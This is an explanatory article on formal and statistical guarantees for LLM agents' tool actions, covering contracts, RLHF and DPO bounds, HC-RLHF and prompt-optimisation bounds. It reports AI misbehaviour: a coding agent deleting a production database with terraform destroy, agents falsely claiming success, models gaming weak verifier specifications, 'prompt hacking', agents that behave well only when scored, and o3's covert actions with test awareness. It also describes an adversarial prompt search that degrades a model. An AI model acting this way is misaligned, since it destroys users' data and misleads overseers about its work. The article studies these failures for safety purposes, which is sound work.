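# Formal guarantees that a language model's actions are correct when system state changes

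## What would it mean to guarantee that an agent's action is correct?

A language model is a program that continues a text, using probabilities it learned from a large body of writing. On its own it can only write, but developers turn it into an *agent* by running it in a loop and connecting it to tools, which are programs and services that look things up, change database records, send messages or delete files. Companies use agents for customer service, software engineering and running cloud systems, and some of the agents' actions are hard or impossible to reverse. A *formal guarantee* is a mathematical proof that a system satisfies a precise statement, given stated assumptions. Such proofs for ordinary programs date back at least to 1969, when Tony Hoare published his logic of preconditions and postconditions. Proofs about agents are harder because a statistical model generates their actions,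 and those actions affect systems that other people and programs are changing at the same time.

On each turn of the loop, the agent receives an observation, which is either the user's request or the result of the last call. The model then chooses what to do next. If it chooses a *tool call*, it writes the tool's name and arguments, and ordinary software around the model carries out the call. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *harness* for this software. The result is added as text to what the model reads on the next turn, and the loop continues until the model writes a final answer instead of a call. The model's only information about the outside systems is therefore what earlier calls returned.

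### The same call, right and wrong

Whether a tool call is right depends on the state of the systems it acts on. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, describes using the coding agent Claude Code with Terraform in February 2026. Terraform creates and deletes cloud resources and lists them in a "state file". Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file behind, so Terraform began to create duplicates of resources that already existed. He stopped it, asked the agent to remove the duplicates, and meanwhile copied the old state file to the new computer. The agent unpacked it, replacing the new list with the old one, and then ran `terraform destroy`, which deletes whatever the state file lists.

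That command would have removed the duplicates if the new list had been in place, but with the old list it removed a course platform's live database, network, load balancers and automated backups. Amazon restored the database about a day later from a copy that Grigorev could not see. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, attributes the root cause to a small setup mistake that obscured the distinction between the real system and what was safe to delete. Inspecting the command's text would not have caught the error, because the text was the same in both cases. This was a fairly easy case because the agent itself had swapped the list. In a company's shared systems, other people make such changes and the agent is not notified.

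### An example: deleting a stored file

An operations agent that manages a company's storage might have a tool, `delete_file(f)`. The company allows a deletion only if no job refers to the file, the owner's approval has not expired, and the file is not locked. A database table holds the jobs, an authorisation service holds the approvals, and the storage system holds the locks.

The *live state* is the condition of all these systems at the moment the deletion takes effect. It is *heterogeneous*: the three systems differ in format, freshness and access rules. The job table may be a copy that lags a few seconds behind the original, while the authorisation service may answer only certain callers. An *observation* is what a call returned when the agent read it, so an agent that consults all three systems holds three observations of different ages. Some observations become outdated even if nobody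 changes anything, such as an approval that expires at noon. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2026) gives a household example, in which a robot breaks a rule if it leaves the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

A *contract* states what a tool needs and what it delivers. The precondition P must hold before the call, and the postcondition Q holds after it; Hoare's notation for this is {P} delete_file(f) {Q}. Writing s for the live state, P for the storage agent is

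no job in s refers to f ∧ time(s) < approval_expiry(f, s) ∧ ¬locked(f, s)

and Q requires that f is gone and every other file is as it was.

Two recent systems write P over something easier to access than s. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), which checks an agent's plans and calls against formal rules, writes P as a condition on the call's inputs. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) writes P over a "trusted" state, a table of typed keys and values built from earlier tool results. When a result fails Q, ToolGate discards it and leaves the table unchanged. This keeps bad data out of the table, but it doesn't undo what the call did to the file. If the storage system deletes f and returns a garbled reply, the table will still list f.

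A *trace* is the record of a run. He and colleagues define it as the sequence of tool calls, each with its arguments and returned result. *Contract2Tool* (2026) also includes the state before and after each call. A *specification* states which actions are allowed or required in which states. It can constrain whole sequences of calls, while a contract constrains one call. For example, one of He and colleagues' rules for an airline agent requires every cancellation to follow a check on the same reservation that returned no flown flights. The matching rule for the storage agent would require an earlier lock check on f that returned "unlocked".

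A run can satisfy that rule and still delete a locked file, because another process may have taken the lock after the check. The rule concerns what a call returned, but the company cares whether the file is locked when the agent deletes it. Much of the difficulty in guaranteeing that an agent's actions are correct lies in ensuring that what a call returned is still true when the agent acts.

### Three senses of "correct"

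A call is *well formed* if it names an existing tool and passes arguments of the right type. Grigorev's `terraform destroy` was well formed, and Amazon's support staff found an explicit request to delete everything. An action is *conformant* if it breaks no rule. A *task* succeeds if the run leaves the outside systems as the user wanted them, which He and colleagues express as a condition on the final state of the environment.

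Completing a task and following the rules are separate requirements, and an agent can meet one without the other. He and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 on 50 airline customer-service tasks, with the rules in its instructions but nothing to enforce them. It completed 32 tasks (64%) but broke a rule in six of those, which left 26 (52%) completed without a violation. It failed the other 18, breaking no rule in 15 of them, so 82% of all runs were free of violations. A customer looking at the result of one of the six tasks completed by breaking a rule would have noticed nothing wrong.

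*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes this as the difference between functional correctness, a relation between inputs and outputs judged when the program ends, and behavioural correctness, which concerns conduct over time relative to goals and constraints. The six tasks pass the functional test and fail the behavioural one. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) treats the share of tasks that pass both, the *safe success rate*, as the main measure of whether enforcement works. Opus's safe success rate in this trial is 52%.

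An agent's own closing message is poor evidence that its actions were correct. Ng and colleagues collected 31 undisputed cases in which an agent or model reported success after a broken, partial, invented or harmful outcome. They selected the cases because they were failures, so the collection can't show how often this happens, but it is reason enough to judge success by checking the systems directly, for instance by comparing database snapshots or rerunning a test suite.

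### Safety and liveness

Some rules forbid things and others demand them, and the two need different kinds of proof. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, model a run as an infinite sequence of states σ (a run that stops repeats its last state for ever) and a property as a set of such sequences. A property P, here any set of runs, is a *safety* property if every run outside it contains a point of no return:

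σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every continuation β, σᵢβ ∉ P

where σᵢ is the first i states of the run. "The agent never deletes a locked file" is of this type, since nothing the agent does later can undo the breach. P is a *liveness* property if no finite stretch α of a run is ever beyond rescue:

for every α there is a continuation β such that αβ ∈ P

"Every approved request eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property, because however long the agent has delayed, it may still answer. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the total correctness of an ordinary program combines the safety property that the program never ends in a state that violates its postcondition with the liveness property that it eventually ends.

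An agent can satisfy many safety properties by doing nothing. In *Session 9 Liveness*, Lamport points out that a rule against two processes being in the same protected stretch of code at once holds trivially if no process ever enters it. Similarly, a storage agent that refuses every request never deletes the wrong file, so a report of zero violations means little unless we also know how much work the agent did. Lamport also notes that a requirement that something happen "within a fixed time" is a safety property, because an observer can see the breach as soon as the time is up. So if a company must erase a customer's data within thirty days, its agent can violate a safety property by doing nothing.

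A program that can only block calls enforces obligations poorly, although it works well for prohibitions. He et al. give the example of a rule that an agent must read a file back after writing it. A guardrail can block the write, but it cannot make the agent do the read. Their system checks before execution that every successful path through the plan includes the read, then checks at the end of the task that no such obligation remains unmet.

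### Kinds of guarantee

Claims that an agent is "reliable" or "safe" differ a good deal in logical strength. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

| Kind of guarantee | What it would state about the storage agent |
|---|---|
| Benchmark score | In 200 test tasks the agent made no forbidden deletion. |
| Average-case bound | Over tasks from a given distribution, the expected share of forbidden deletions is at most ε. |
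| Probabilistic bound per run | From the state this run has reached, the probability of a forbidden deletion is at most δ. |
| Per-action proof | Every deletion the agent carries out satisfies P. |

A benchmark score measures an agent's performance only on the tasks in the benchmark, which are seldom a random sample of the agent's real work. Even if they were, an agent that completed 200 tasks without a violation could still have a true violation rate of up to about 1.5%, at 95% confidence.

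An average-case bound extends to untried tasks if they come from the same distribution as the tested ones. It suits preference training (RLHF and DPO, which adjust a model's weights towards outputs that people prefer) and automatic prompt search, since both work by raising a score over many examples. Individual actions can still be wrong. At an error rate of 0.1%, an agent that makes 10,000 deletions a month would be expected to delete ten files it should have kept, and the bound does not identify which ones.

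A per-run bound applies to the run in progress. Wang and Wei's monitor learns from past runs how likely an agent is to move from one simplified state to another, estimates the chance that the current run will stay safe, and intervenes when that chance drops below a threshold. In tests with household agents, intervening by prompting the agent to reconsider cut unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the unmonitored agent's task completion. About a third of the unsafe behaviour remained, and the safety estimate is only as accurate as the learned model.

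Only the per-action proof makes a universal claim, and even that claim does not cover the whole task. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and found that the guarantees of runtime monitors cover single steps or short horizons, and that no system gave a formally grounded guarantee of safety for a whole task.

Which of these claims can be made depends largely on how a rule is enforced. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) ranks constraints from weakest to strongest by whether they appear only in the prompt, are tested by code, or are impossible to violate because the model lacks the capability. An instruction never to delete locked files can improve a benchmark score, but a per-action proof needs code that tests the lock or an agent without a delete tool. After his accident, Grigorev took the capability away from the agent. He now reviews every Terraform plan and runs every command himself,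 which is very secure but means he again does the work he had given to the agent.

### What a proof takes for granted

Even a per-action proof is conditional. It shows that every action the agent carries out satisfies the specification if the trusted base works as assumed and the environment behaves as the model of it describes. The assumptions about the trusted base, the model of the environment, and the specification can each be wrong while the proof remains valid.

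Specifications can have bugs, like any other code. He and colleagues report no violations for their full system across 207 tasks and four language models, measured against 98 formulas that they produced with a language model's help and checked by hand. While auditing the results, they found that some rules were encoded incorrectly and others were missing, and they fixed both problems. "No violations" therefore means only that the system did not violate the formulas. Similarly, a system could enforce the storage agent's three conditions perfectly and still fail to account for a court order to preserve the file.

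Errors in the model of the environment are harder to notice. He et al. prove plans correct by assuming that a tool's postcondition will hold after a call whenever its precondition held before it. Suppose a job refers to a whole folder, but the check searches the job table only for the name of a file in that folder. The check returns "no reference", the proof succeeds, and the job loses its input. Their system halts when a result contradicts a postcondition, since the contract must have been unsound, but by then the call has already run.

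The *trusted base* is the set of components that must work as assumed. For the storage agent, it includes the checking program, the clock and the three systems that supply the facts. The proof also assumes that the agent cannot bypass the check. Ng and colleagues list this requirement among their design principles as complete mediation, meaning that every interaction between the model and the world passes through the harness. If a forgotten credential let the agent reach the storage system directly, the proof would not cover deletions made that way.

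The language model need not belong to the trusted base. The monitor from He and colleagues checks each proposed call against the rules whether or not the model has followed its plan, so its guarantee does not depend on the model's judgement. If the model itself decides whether an approval is still valid, it joins the trusted base, and the guarantee can be no stronger than what anyone can prove about the model.

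## What can preference training guarantee?

Suppose no program checks the storage agent's actions, and the model alone decides whether to delete a file. Any guarantee must then come from the model's training. The main method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Developers first train the model on good example answers, which produces a *reference model*, π_ref. They then show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use these choices to fit a *reward model* r that scores each answer. Finally, they adjust the model's weights so that its answers get higher scores.

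The reward model rests on an assumption about how people choose. If x is the prompt, the probability that a person prefers answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ depends only on the difference in reward:

Pr(y⁺ preferred) = S(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where S(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The last stage then looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward, with prompts drawn from the training distribution and answers drawn from the model. The second term penalizes the model for moving away from the reference model. The KL divergence measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, models tend to drift towards answers that the reward model overrates.

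*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no separate reward model. It uses the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution, which Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, extend to include a cost for harmful answers. Without that cost, the solution is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

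where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for r and putting the result into the formula for people's choices cancels Z, and leaves a loss that contains only the two policies:

−E[log S(β log(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)))]

Minimising it makes preferred answers more likely, relative to the reference model, and rejected answers less likely.

The RLHF objective is an average over training prompts and the model's own answers, and the DPO objective is an average over a collection of comparisons. Even reaching the optimum would prove only that no other policy has a better average. The score predicts which of two texts people would prefer, so it is not a specification. Because it depends only on the prompt and the answer, the formula does not include whether file f is locked when the deletion takes effect, and this limit applies however well the model is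 trained.

### A limit on average cost

People often prefer answers that are helpful but harmful, so a single score mixes two goals. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated them. Their annotators ranked answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and also labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The harmlessness data trained a *cost model* C, which gives unsafe answers positive numbers and safe ones negative numbers. The authors first wrote their goal as

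maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every x and every y the model produces

Keeping the cost of every possible response below zero would come close to a per-action guarantee, but the authors found this hard to achieve with reinforcement learning. They instead limited the expected cost, E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0, where d is an adjustable margin. Many later methods make the same change, and *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) gives much the same reason for it, that the stricter limit is hard to enforce with neural networks.

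The change matters a great deal. Suppose 99% of a model's responses have a cost of −1 and the other 1% have a cost of +50. The average is

0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 50 = −0.49

so the model passes a threshold of zero, although one response in a hundred is severely harmful. For the storage agent, 99 harmless deletions would make up for one disastrous one.

Something similar happened when Liu and colleagues compared several models under a cost limit of zero, generating five responses to each of 2,000 prompts. The version they judged best had a mean cost of −0.58 with a spread of 16.70. If that spread is a standard deviation and the costs roughly follow a bell curve, nearly half of the responses had a cost above zero. Another version had a mean cost of −9.47 but earned less reward. When lower cost means less reward, maximising reward under a limit on average cost tends to push the average towards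 the limit.

### High-confidence RLHF

Safe RLHF aims for a low average harmfulness score but doesn't prove that the finished model has one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds that proof with a method called HC-RLHF. This is probably the strongest formal result about preference training so far.

1. Split the prompts into a training set and a safety set, which training never uses.
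2. Train the model to maximise reward while keeping the average cost, plus a margin, below a limit τ. The margin grows with the standard deviation of the costs. The authors make it larger than a single statistical test would need, because an optimiser that checks the same data over and over will find models that look safe by luck.
3. Let the trained model answer the m prompts in the safety set, score the answers with the cost model, and compute an upper bound on the true average: U = mean cost − τ + t · sd/√m. Here sd is the standard deviation of the costs, and t comes from Student's t-distribution at confidence level 1 − δ.
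4. If U ≤ 0, return the model. Otherwise return "no solution found", and the developers can keep their old model.

Let g be the returned model's true average cost minus τ, with g = 0 if the method returns no model. The theorem states that

Pr(g ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

The guarantee holds because a model whose true average cost is too high can pass only if U falls below that cost, which happens with probability at most δ.

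The developer chooses δ, the maximum chance that the procedure returns a model over the limit. The experiments used 0.1. A smaller δ gives more confidence about the model's average cost, but it doesn't make a harmful response less likely. For example, on 4,000 safety prompts with the expected mix of responses, the model with the −1 and +50 costs would have a U of about −0.39, and HC-RLHF would return it. That result would be correct, because the model's average cost is below zero. δ also doesn't limit the share of *returned* models that are over the limit. With δ at 0.1, if the procedure returned a model in only one run out of five, up to half of those models could be over the limit without contradicting the theorem.

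The theorem also assumes that the safety prompts are independent samples from the distribution that the model will face in use. According to the paper, this assumption fails if users change how they phrase requests or if harmful prompts become more common. An agent's successive calls within a run are not independent, so a developer would have to sample whole runs.

The t-based bound also assumes that the average of the sampled costs is roughly normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples but less so if disasters are very rare. The paper also gives a bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, which only requires the costs to lie in a known range. This bound is harder to meet. With costs between −1 and +50, the example model would fail with 4,000 prompts and need about 12,500 to pass.

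The largest assumption is that the cost model measures what the company cares about. Dai and colleagues' cost models agreed with people's safety labels on 85% to 96% of test responses. Those labels also set zero as the border between safe and unsafe. HC-RLHF trains its cost model on comparisons alone, which depend only on differences in cost. Adding 5 to every cost would fit the comparisons equally well but could turn a passing model into a failing one.

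The HC-RLHF experiments used three small models: Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B. The guarantee itself was tested only on the smallest, with δ = 0.1 and τ = 0, and there were no failures in 30 trials. At 95% confidence, this puts the failure rate below about 9.5%, just inside the promised 10%. Every candidate model passed the safety test, so the trials did not show whether the method would reject an unsafe one. In a separate experiment on LLaMA3.2-3B, HC-RLHF met all five cost limits, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, but each limit was tested only once. When a language model compared the two methods' LLaMA models for harmlessness on 100 prompts, it preferred HC-RLHF's answer on 46 and Safe RLHF's on 29, with 25 ties.

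A developer could get a more useful guarantee from the same test by measuring the violation rate. If an exact checker scored each action 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the average score would be the violation rate, and the test could bound that rate at, say, 0.1%. The test could not bound the rate at zero, because Hoeffding's bound stays above zero for any finite sample.

### Looking at the worst cases

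*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a form of RLHF that maximises the average reward over only the worst fraction α of responses, rather than over all of them. This average is called *conditional value-at-risk*. The same measure applied to costs would catch the example model, since its worst 1% of responses have an average cost of +50. But if the disasters occurred once in 10,000 responses, they would make up only 1% of that worst 1%, and its average cost would be −0.49 again, so the measure would miss them.

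Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare whole distributions of cost, aiming for a trained model that is no more likely than the reference model to exceed any given cost. This goal is relative, so if the reference model deletes the wrong file 1% of the time, the trained model could do the same and still meet it. The training objective is weaker than the goal because it adds up the improvements across the distribution without subtracting any deterioration. A model could therefore satisfy the objective by improving on ordinary responses while its rarest ones got worse.

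### Small error rates over many actions

Even a very good average becomes a problem once an agent acts often. If each action has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in 1,000 actions is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

To bring this down to 1%, the model could make only about one error per 100,000 actions. Confirming that rate by testing, at 95% confidence, would take around 300,000 consecutive actions without an error, and the developer would have to repeat the test after each significant change to the model.

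Errors often aren't independent. If the storage agent misreads one kind of lock record, it may make no errors for months and then hundreds in a day. The expected number is still one per 1,000 actions, but the chance that a given batch contains any error could be far below 63%. However, a company might find clustered errors harder to recover from.

### What "certifiable" covers

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, use a name that suggests something stronger than a limit on the average. Their method maximises

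E[r(x, y)] − λ · max(E[C(x, y)] − d, 0)

so the model pays a penalty only while its expected cost is above the limit d. Their theorem concerns a policy that maximises this objective exactly. Such a policy earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit, and its expected cost is at most d + ε, provided that λ ≥ R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward. The idea is that going further over the limit would cost more in penalties than it could bring in reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 10 and ε is 0.01, λ must be at least 1,000.

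The theorem's guarantee therefore applies to the average score from a learned classifier, for a perfectly optimal policy. Developers who train a large neural network can't know whether they have reached such a policy. In practice, the method also uses a fixed, moderate λ without knowledge of R_max, and the paper states that its objective enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)". HC-RLHF offers more assurance because it tests the finished model and doesn't depend on how good the training was.

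The cost model in Pandit and colleagues may be the more useful contribution. They train it on safe and unsafe labels instead of comparisons, because a comparison forces one of two harmless answers to have the higher cost. For example, when an answer advised a novelist to have a character call a locksmith, Safe RLHF's cost model scored it 0.80, well into the unsafe range, while the new model scored it 0.05. The new model agrees with human judgements about 92% of the time, which is good for a training signal but means that about one in twelve of its judgements is wrong.

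### Training on a verifier's verdict

Some training replaces human preferences with a program that checks each answer. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier proves that code meets its written preconditions and postconditions. The model wrote a program, the compiler and verifier checked it, and training raised the probability of programs that passed.

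The verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but Tan found that the models were exploiting weak specifications instead of solving the intended problems. The storage company could also write a weak specification. If its postcondition for delete_file(f) required only that f is gone, a program that deleted the whole folder would receive full reward. Tan removed the tasks with weak specifications and let the models try again using the verifier's feedback. On this refined set, training raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

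The verifier's proofs apply only to the programs that pass, not to the model that wrote them. After training, the model still failed more than two-thirds of the refined tasks. These failures do little harm if the verifier also checks every program before anyone runs it, because training then just makes a usable program more likely. If the developers stop using the verifier after training, new programs come with no proof. Similarly, an agent that learned from a perfect checker of deletions might have a very low error rate, but someone would still have to check each new deletion.

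### Limits on training in general

In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue that no amount of training can remove errors altogether if it only changes how likely each output is. The exact solution behind DPO multiplies the reference model's probability by an exponential, which is always positive, so any output that was possible before training remains possible afterwards. With β = 0.1, lowering an output's reward by 1.4 cuts its odds about a millionfold, but no finite penalty reduces them to zero.

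This argument assumes that training preserves the set of possible outputs and that the system samples from all of them. Developers can avoid the second condition, for example by having the system always choose the most likely next word, but the resulting output may still be wrong. A one-in-a-billion chance of a wrong deletion may be acceptable, but it is harder to show that the chance is that small.

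*Norms at a Price* (Baum, Binkytė and Jahn, 2026) argues that good training scores can't rule out an agent that behaves correctly only when its work may be scored. For example, one storage agent might always respect locks, while another respects them only when its work may be scored. If they behave identically in every scored run, they receive identical scores, and training has no way to prefer the first. Adding disguised tests doesn't solve this, because those runs are scored too. This becomes a practical risk if agents do some work that nobody scores and a model can identify such work with better than chance accuracy. The paper doesn't claim that training usually produces the second agent.

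Training OpenAI's o3 model against covert actions cut their rate from 13.0% to 0.4% across 26 evaluations. During this training, the model also became more likely to remark that it was being tested (from 2.3% to 4.5%), so some of the improvement may come from recognising tests. The theory survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) treats it as an open question whether anyone can mathematically guarantee that a model will not behave harmfully.

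### What preference training does well

Preference training nevertheless makes errors much less common. After three rounds of Safe RLHF, the share of responses that human labelers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on Dai and colleagues' evaluation prompts. Part of the drop came from researchers attacking the model between rounds and adding the successful prompts to the training data.

A lower error rate is useful even if a separate program checks every action. If half of an agent's proposed deletions break a rule, the checker blocks them and the agent finishes little of its work. If only one in forty breaks a rule, most tasks can go ahead. The checker's guarantee is the same in both cases, but the safe success rate will usually be much higher in the second.

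Training can also help in situations that no rule covers, such as the court order missing from the storage company's three conditions. A well-trained model that had read an email about the order might leave the file alone and ask someone first.

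## What can prompt optimisation guarantee?

Preference training changes a model's weights, which many companies cannot do because they use the model through another company's service. They can still change the *prompt*, the instructions that the model reads before each task. The storage agent's prompt, for example, might tell it to check for locks before deleting a file. *Prompt optimisation* automates the search for wording that works well. A program proposes instructions, runs the agent on sample tasks, scores the results, revises the instructions and keeps the version that scores best.

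### How an optimiser revises a prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe an optimiser in which a language model reads the records of earlier runs and rewrites the prompt in response. The developers supply sample tasks and a metric that scores each result from 0 to 1. GEPA splits the tasks into a feedback set and a validation set, scores the starting prompt on the validation set, and then repeats four steps until it has used up its budget of runs:

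1. Pick a prompt from the pool. GEPA chooses among the prompts that hold the best score on at least one validation task, and favours those that lead on many.
2. Run the agent with that prompt on a few feedback tasks. Collect the traces, the scores and any text the evaluator produces, such as a compiler's error message.
3. Give this material to a language model, which looks for the cause of each failure and writes a revised prompt.
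4. Run the revised prompt on the same few tasks. If its average score is higher, add it to the pool and score it on the whole validation set.

GEPA returns the prompt with the best average score on the validation set. With Qwen3 8B, a small open model, GEPA raised the average test score over six benchmarks from 45.23 to 54.85, using about 3,900 runs per benchmark. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights, reached 48.91 with 24,000 runs.

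The objective is again an average over a distribution of tasks, so even the best possible prompt may produce wrong actions on some of them. The search can also lower performance. A variant of GEPA that also merges parts of different prompts reduced Qwen's score on an instruction-following benchmark from 36.90 to 28.23.

Other optimisers need no scored examples. In *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026), a language model compares the outputs of two prompts against criteria in ordinary language, and a second call uses the feedback to rewrite the losing prompt. As in preference training, the problem is that the comparison covers only what the agent wrote. If a criterion requires the storage agent to confirm that it checked for locks, a prompt that tells the agent to write "lock checked" may win even if the agent never checks. Singhal and colleagues call such results *prompt hacking*.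 A separate model flagged 37% of PrefPO's prompts for it, and 86% of those from TextGrad, an older optimiser.

### From a measured score to a true error rate

An optimiser measures errors on sample tasks, while the company wants to know the error rate on future ones. The two can differ because a search through enough prompts will find some that do well on the samples by luck. A standard theorem, which Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, apply to prompts, allows for this by counting every prompt that the search could have returned. Suppose there are N possible prompts, and n sample tasks drawn independently from the same distribution as the future tasks. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every one of the prompts satisfies

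true error ≤ measured error + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens, so ln N is about 216. For 1,000 samples and 95% confidence, the gap is

√((216.4 + 3.0) / 2000) ≈ 0.33

Under this bound, a prompt that made no errors on the samples could therefore still have a true error rate of 33%. The gap grows with prompt length. At 500 tokens it is greater than 1, which makes the bound useless because no error rate can exceed 100%.

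The company can get a much better figure by choosing the prompt first and then testing it on 1,000 fresh tasks. N is then 1, and the gap shrinks to √(3.0 / 2000) ≈ 0.04. If someone uses the results to revise the prompt, the new version needs another set of fresh tasks.

If the chosen prompt makes no errors in the fresh test, a direct calculation gives an even tighter bound. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.3% would complete 1,000 independent trials without a failure about 5% of the time. A perfect result therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is at most about 0.3%, which could still mean 30 wrong deletions in 10,000.

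These figures apply only to the exact prompt that the company tested. If a developer adds even one sentence, the new prompt has no bound. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to look for harmless-looking additions that lower a model's score. The prompt it found kept the task description and the required answer format but added trivia, such as the fact that honey never spoils. GPT-5 Mini's success rate on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model began ending its responses with the format's placeholder instead of an answer. Ordinary edits will usually matter much less, since GEPA selected this text because it lowered the score.

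### Tighter bounds for plausible prompts

The bound of 0.33 is loose because it treats every string of 20 tokens alike, and nearly all of them are gibberish. *PAC-Bayes* bounds (the first part stands for "probably approximately correct") start from a prior, which gives each prompt a probability before anyone looks at the sample tasks. Akinwande and colleagues had the idea of using a language model as the prior, so that fluent text gets a higher probability than gibberish. If P is the probability of the chosen prompt, the bound becomes

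true error ≤ measured error + √((ln(1/P) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1))

Suppose the language model gives each of the 20 tokens a probability of 1 in 20. Then ln(1/P) is about 60 instead of 216, and the gap for 1,000 samples falls from 0.33 to 0.19.

The experiments used CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to short descriptions, with the descriptions as prompts. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, one set of handwritten prompts had a test error of 25.6%. The bound that counts all prompts equally was 44.8%, and the PAC-Bayes bound was 31.9%, which is unusually close for this kind of theory. The PAC-Bayes bound assumes that CLIP was not trained on the sample images, which the researchers could not check because CLIP's training data is not public.

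The bounds loosen quickly when there are few samples. On a simpler set of images with ten classes and 20 examples of each, the PAC-Bayes bound on error was 63.4% for prompts whose test error was 13.8%. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) tried to improve on this by conditioning the prior on the task. Before measuring how likely a prompt was, they gave the language model a sentence explaining that the text would be a prompt for detecting hate speech. They also had the optimiser minimise the bound, which favours prompts that are accurate and that the language model rates as likely.

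With at most 160 examples, this search selected the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which had a test error of 11.2% and an error bound of 46.8% at 90% confidence. When the prior had no description of the task, the best bound was 88.2%. Optimising for accuracy alone produced a long question about prejudice and intent to cause harm, with the lowest error on the training examples (8.7%) but a higher test error (14.1%) and a bound above 100%. The shorter prompt generalised better, as the theory predicts. However, a coin toss is wrong half the time on a yes-or-no question, so a bound of 46.8% is of little use to a company deciding whether to let an agent delete files. Testing on new tasks is simpler and usually gives a stronger result, if the company can set enough tasks aside.

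### Bounding something other than the average

PAC-Bayes bounds limit the average error, which can hide rare disasters. Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Risk Control*, let the developer choose what to limit. The developer supplies a list of candidate prompts, a way of scoring the loss from each response, a measure of risk and a limit α. The method computes an upper bound on each prompt's risk from a validation set, and returns the prompts whose bounds are below α. The guarantee covers all the returned prompts together:

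Pr(every returned prompt has a true risk of at most α) ≥ 1 − δ

The risk can be the mean loss or the average loss over the worst responses. It can also be *value at risk*, the level that a chosen share of losses stays below, or the Gini coefficient, which measures how unevenly losses fall across users. In the paper's example, a company is choosing among 25 prompts for a chatbot and wants to be 95% confident that at least 92.5% of responses have a toxicity score below 0.05. It can then deploy the prompt with the most helpful answers among those that pass.

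The remaining 7.5% of responses could be as toxic as the scale allows. The storage company could require a stricter limit, such as at most one rule-breaking deletion in 1,000, but that would still be an average-case bound.

Prompt Risk Control works well with an optimiser. GEPA could produce 25 candidate prompts from one set of tasks, and the company could then compare them on another. Choosing among 25 prompts with 1,000 fresh samples gives a gap of only about 0.06 by the formula for a finite set. Like the safety test in HC-RLHF, which serves the same purpose, this final test needs samples that match the tasks in use, although Zollo and colleagues extend some of their bounds to cases where the distribution shifts. The test also assumes that nobody changes the model without the developer's knowledge. A company that rents its model has to trust the provider to disclose any changes, because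 an update would make the test results out of date even if the prompt stayed the same.

### A trial on infrastructure code

In *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Jouini (2026) tested GEPA on work that a program can check. The benchmark has 186 requests for cloud resources, and the model answers each with a Terraform configuration. A configuration passes if it gets through three stages: Terraform validates its syntax and settings, Terraform plans the changes, and a policy engine checks it against formal rules for that request.

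The agent used Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a small model, and could look up documentation. GEPA had 124 training tasks, 20 validation tasks and 80 runs. The larger GPT-5.4 read the failures and rewrote the instructions. The number of requests that passed rose from 85 (45.7%) to 99 (53.2%). With the new prompt, the agent solved 24 requests that it had failed with the old one, but failed ten that it had previously solved.

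Jouini used McNemar's test, which counts only the 34 requests whose outcome changed. If the two prompts were equally good, each change would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 2.6% of the time (p = 0.026). This is reasonable evidence of an average improvement on these requests, though each version was run only once.

The final score is weaker evidence of performance on new requests. The training set is exactly two-thirds the size of the 186-task benchmark, and if its tasks came from that benchmark, the score includes tasks that the optimiser learned from. Some of the instructions the optimiser wrote are very specific, such as which version name to give for one type of database. These would help with a repeated request but do little for an unfamiliar one.

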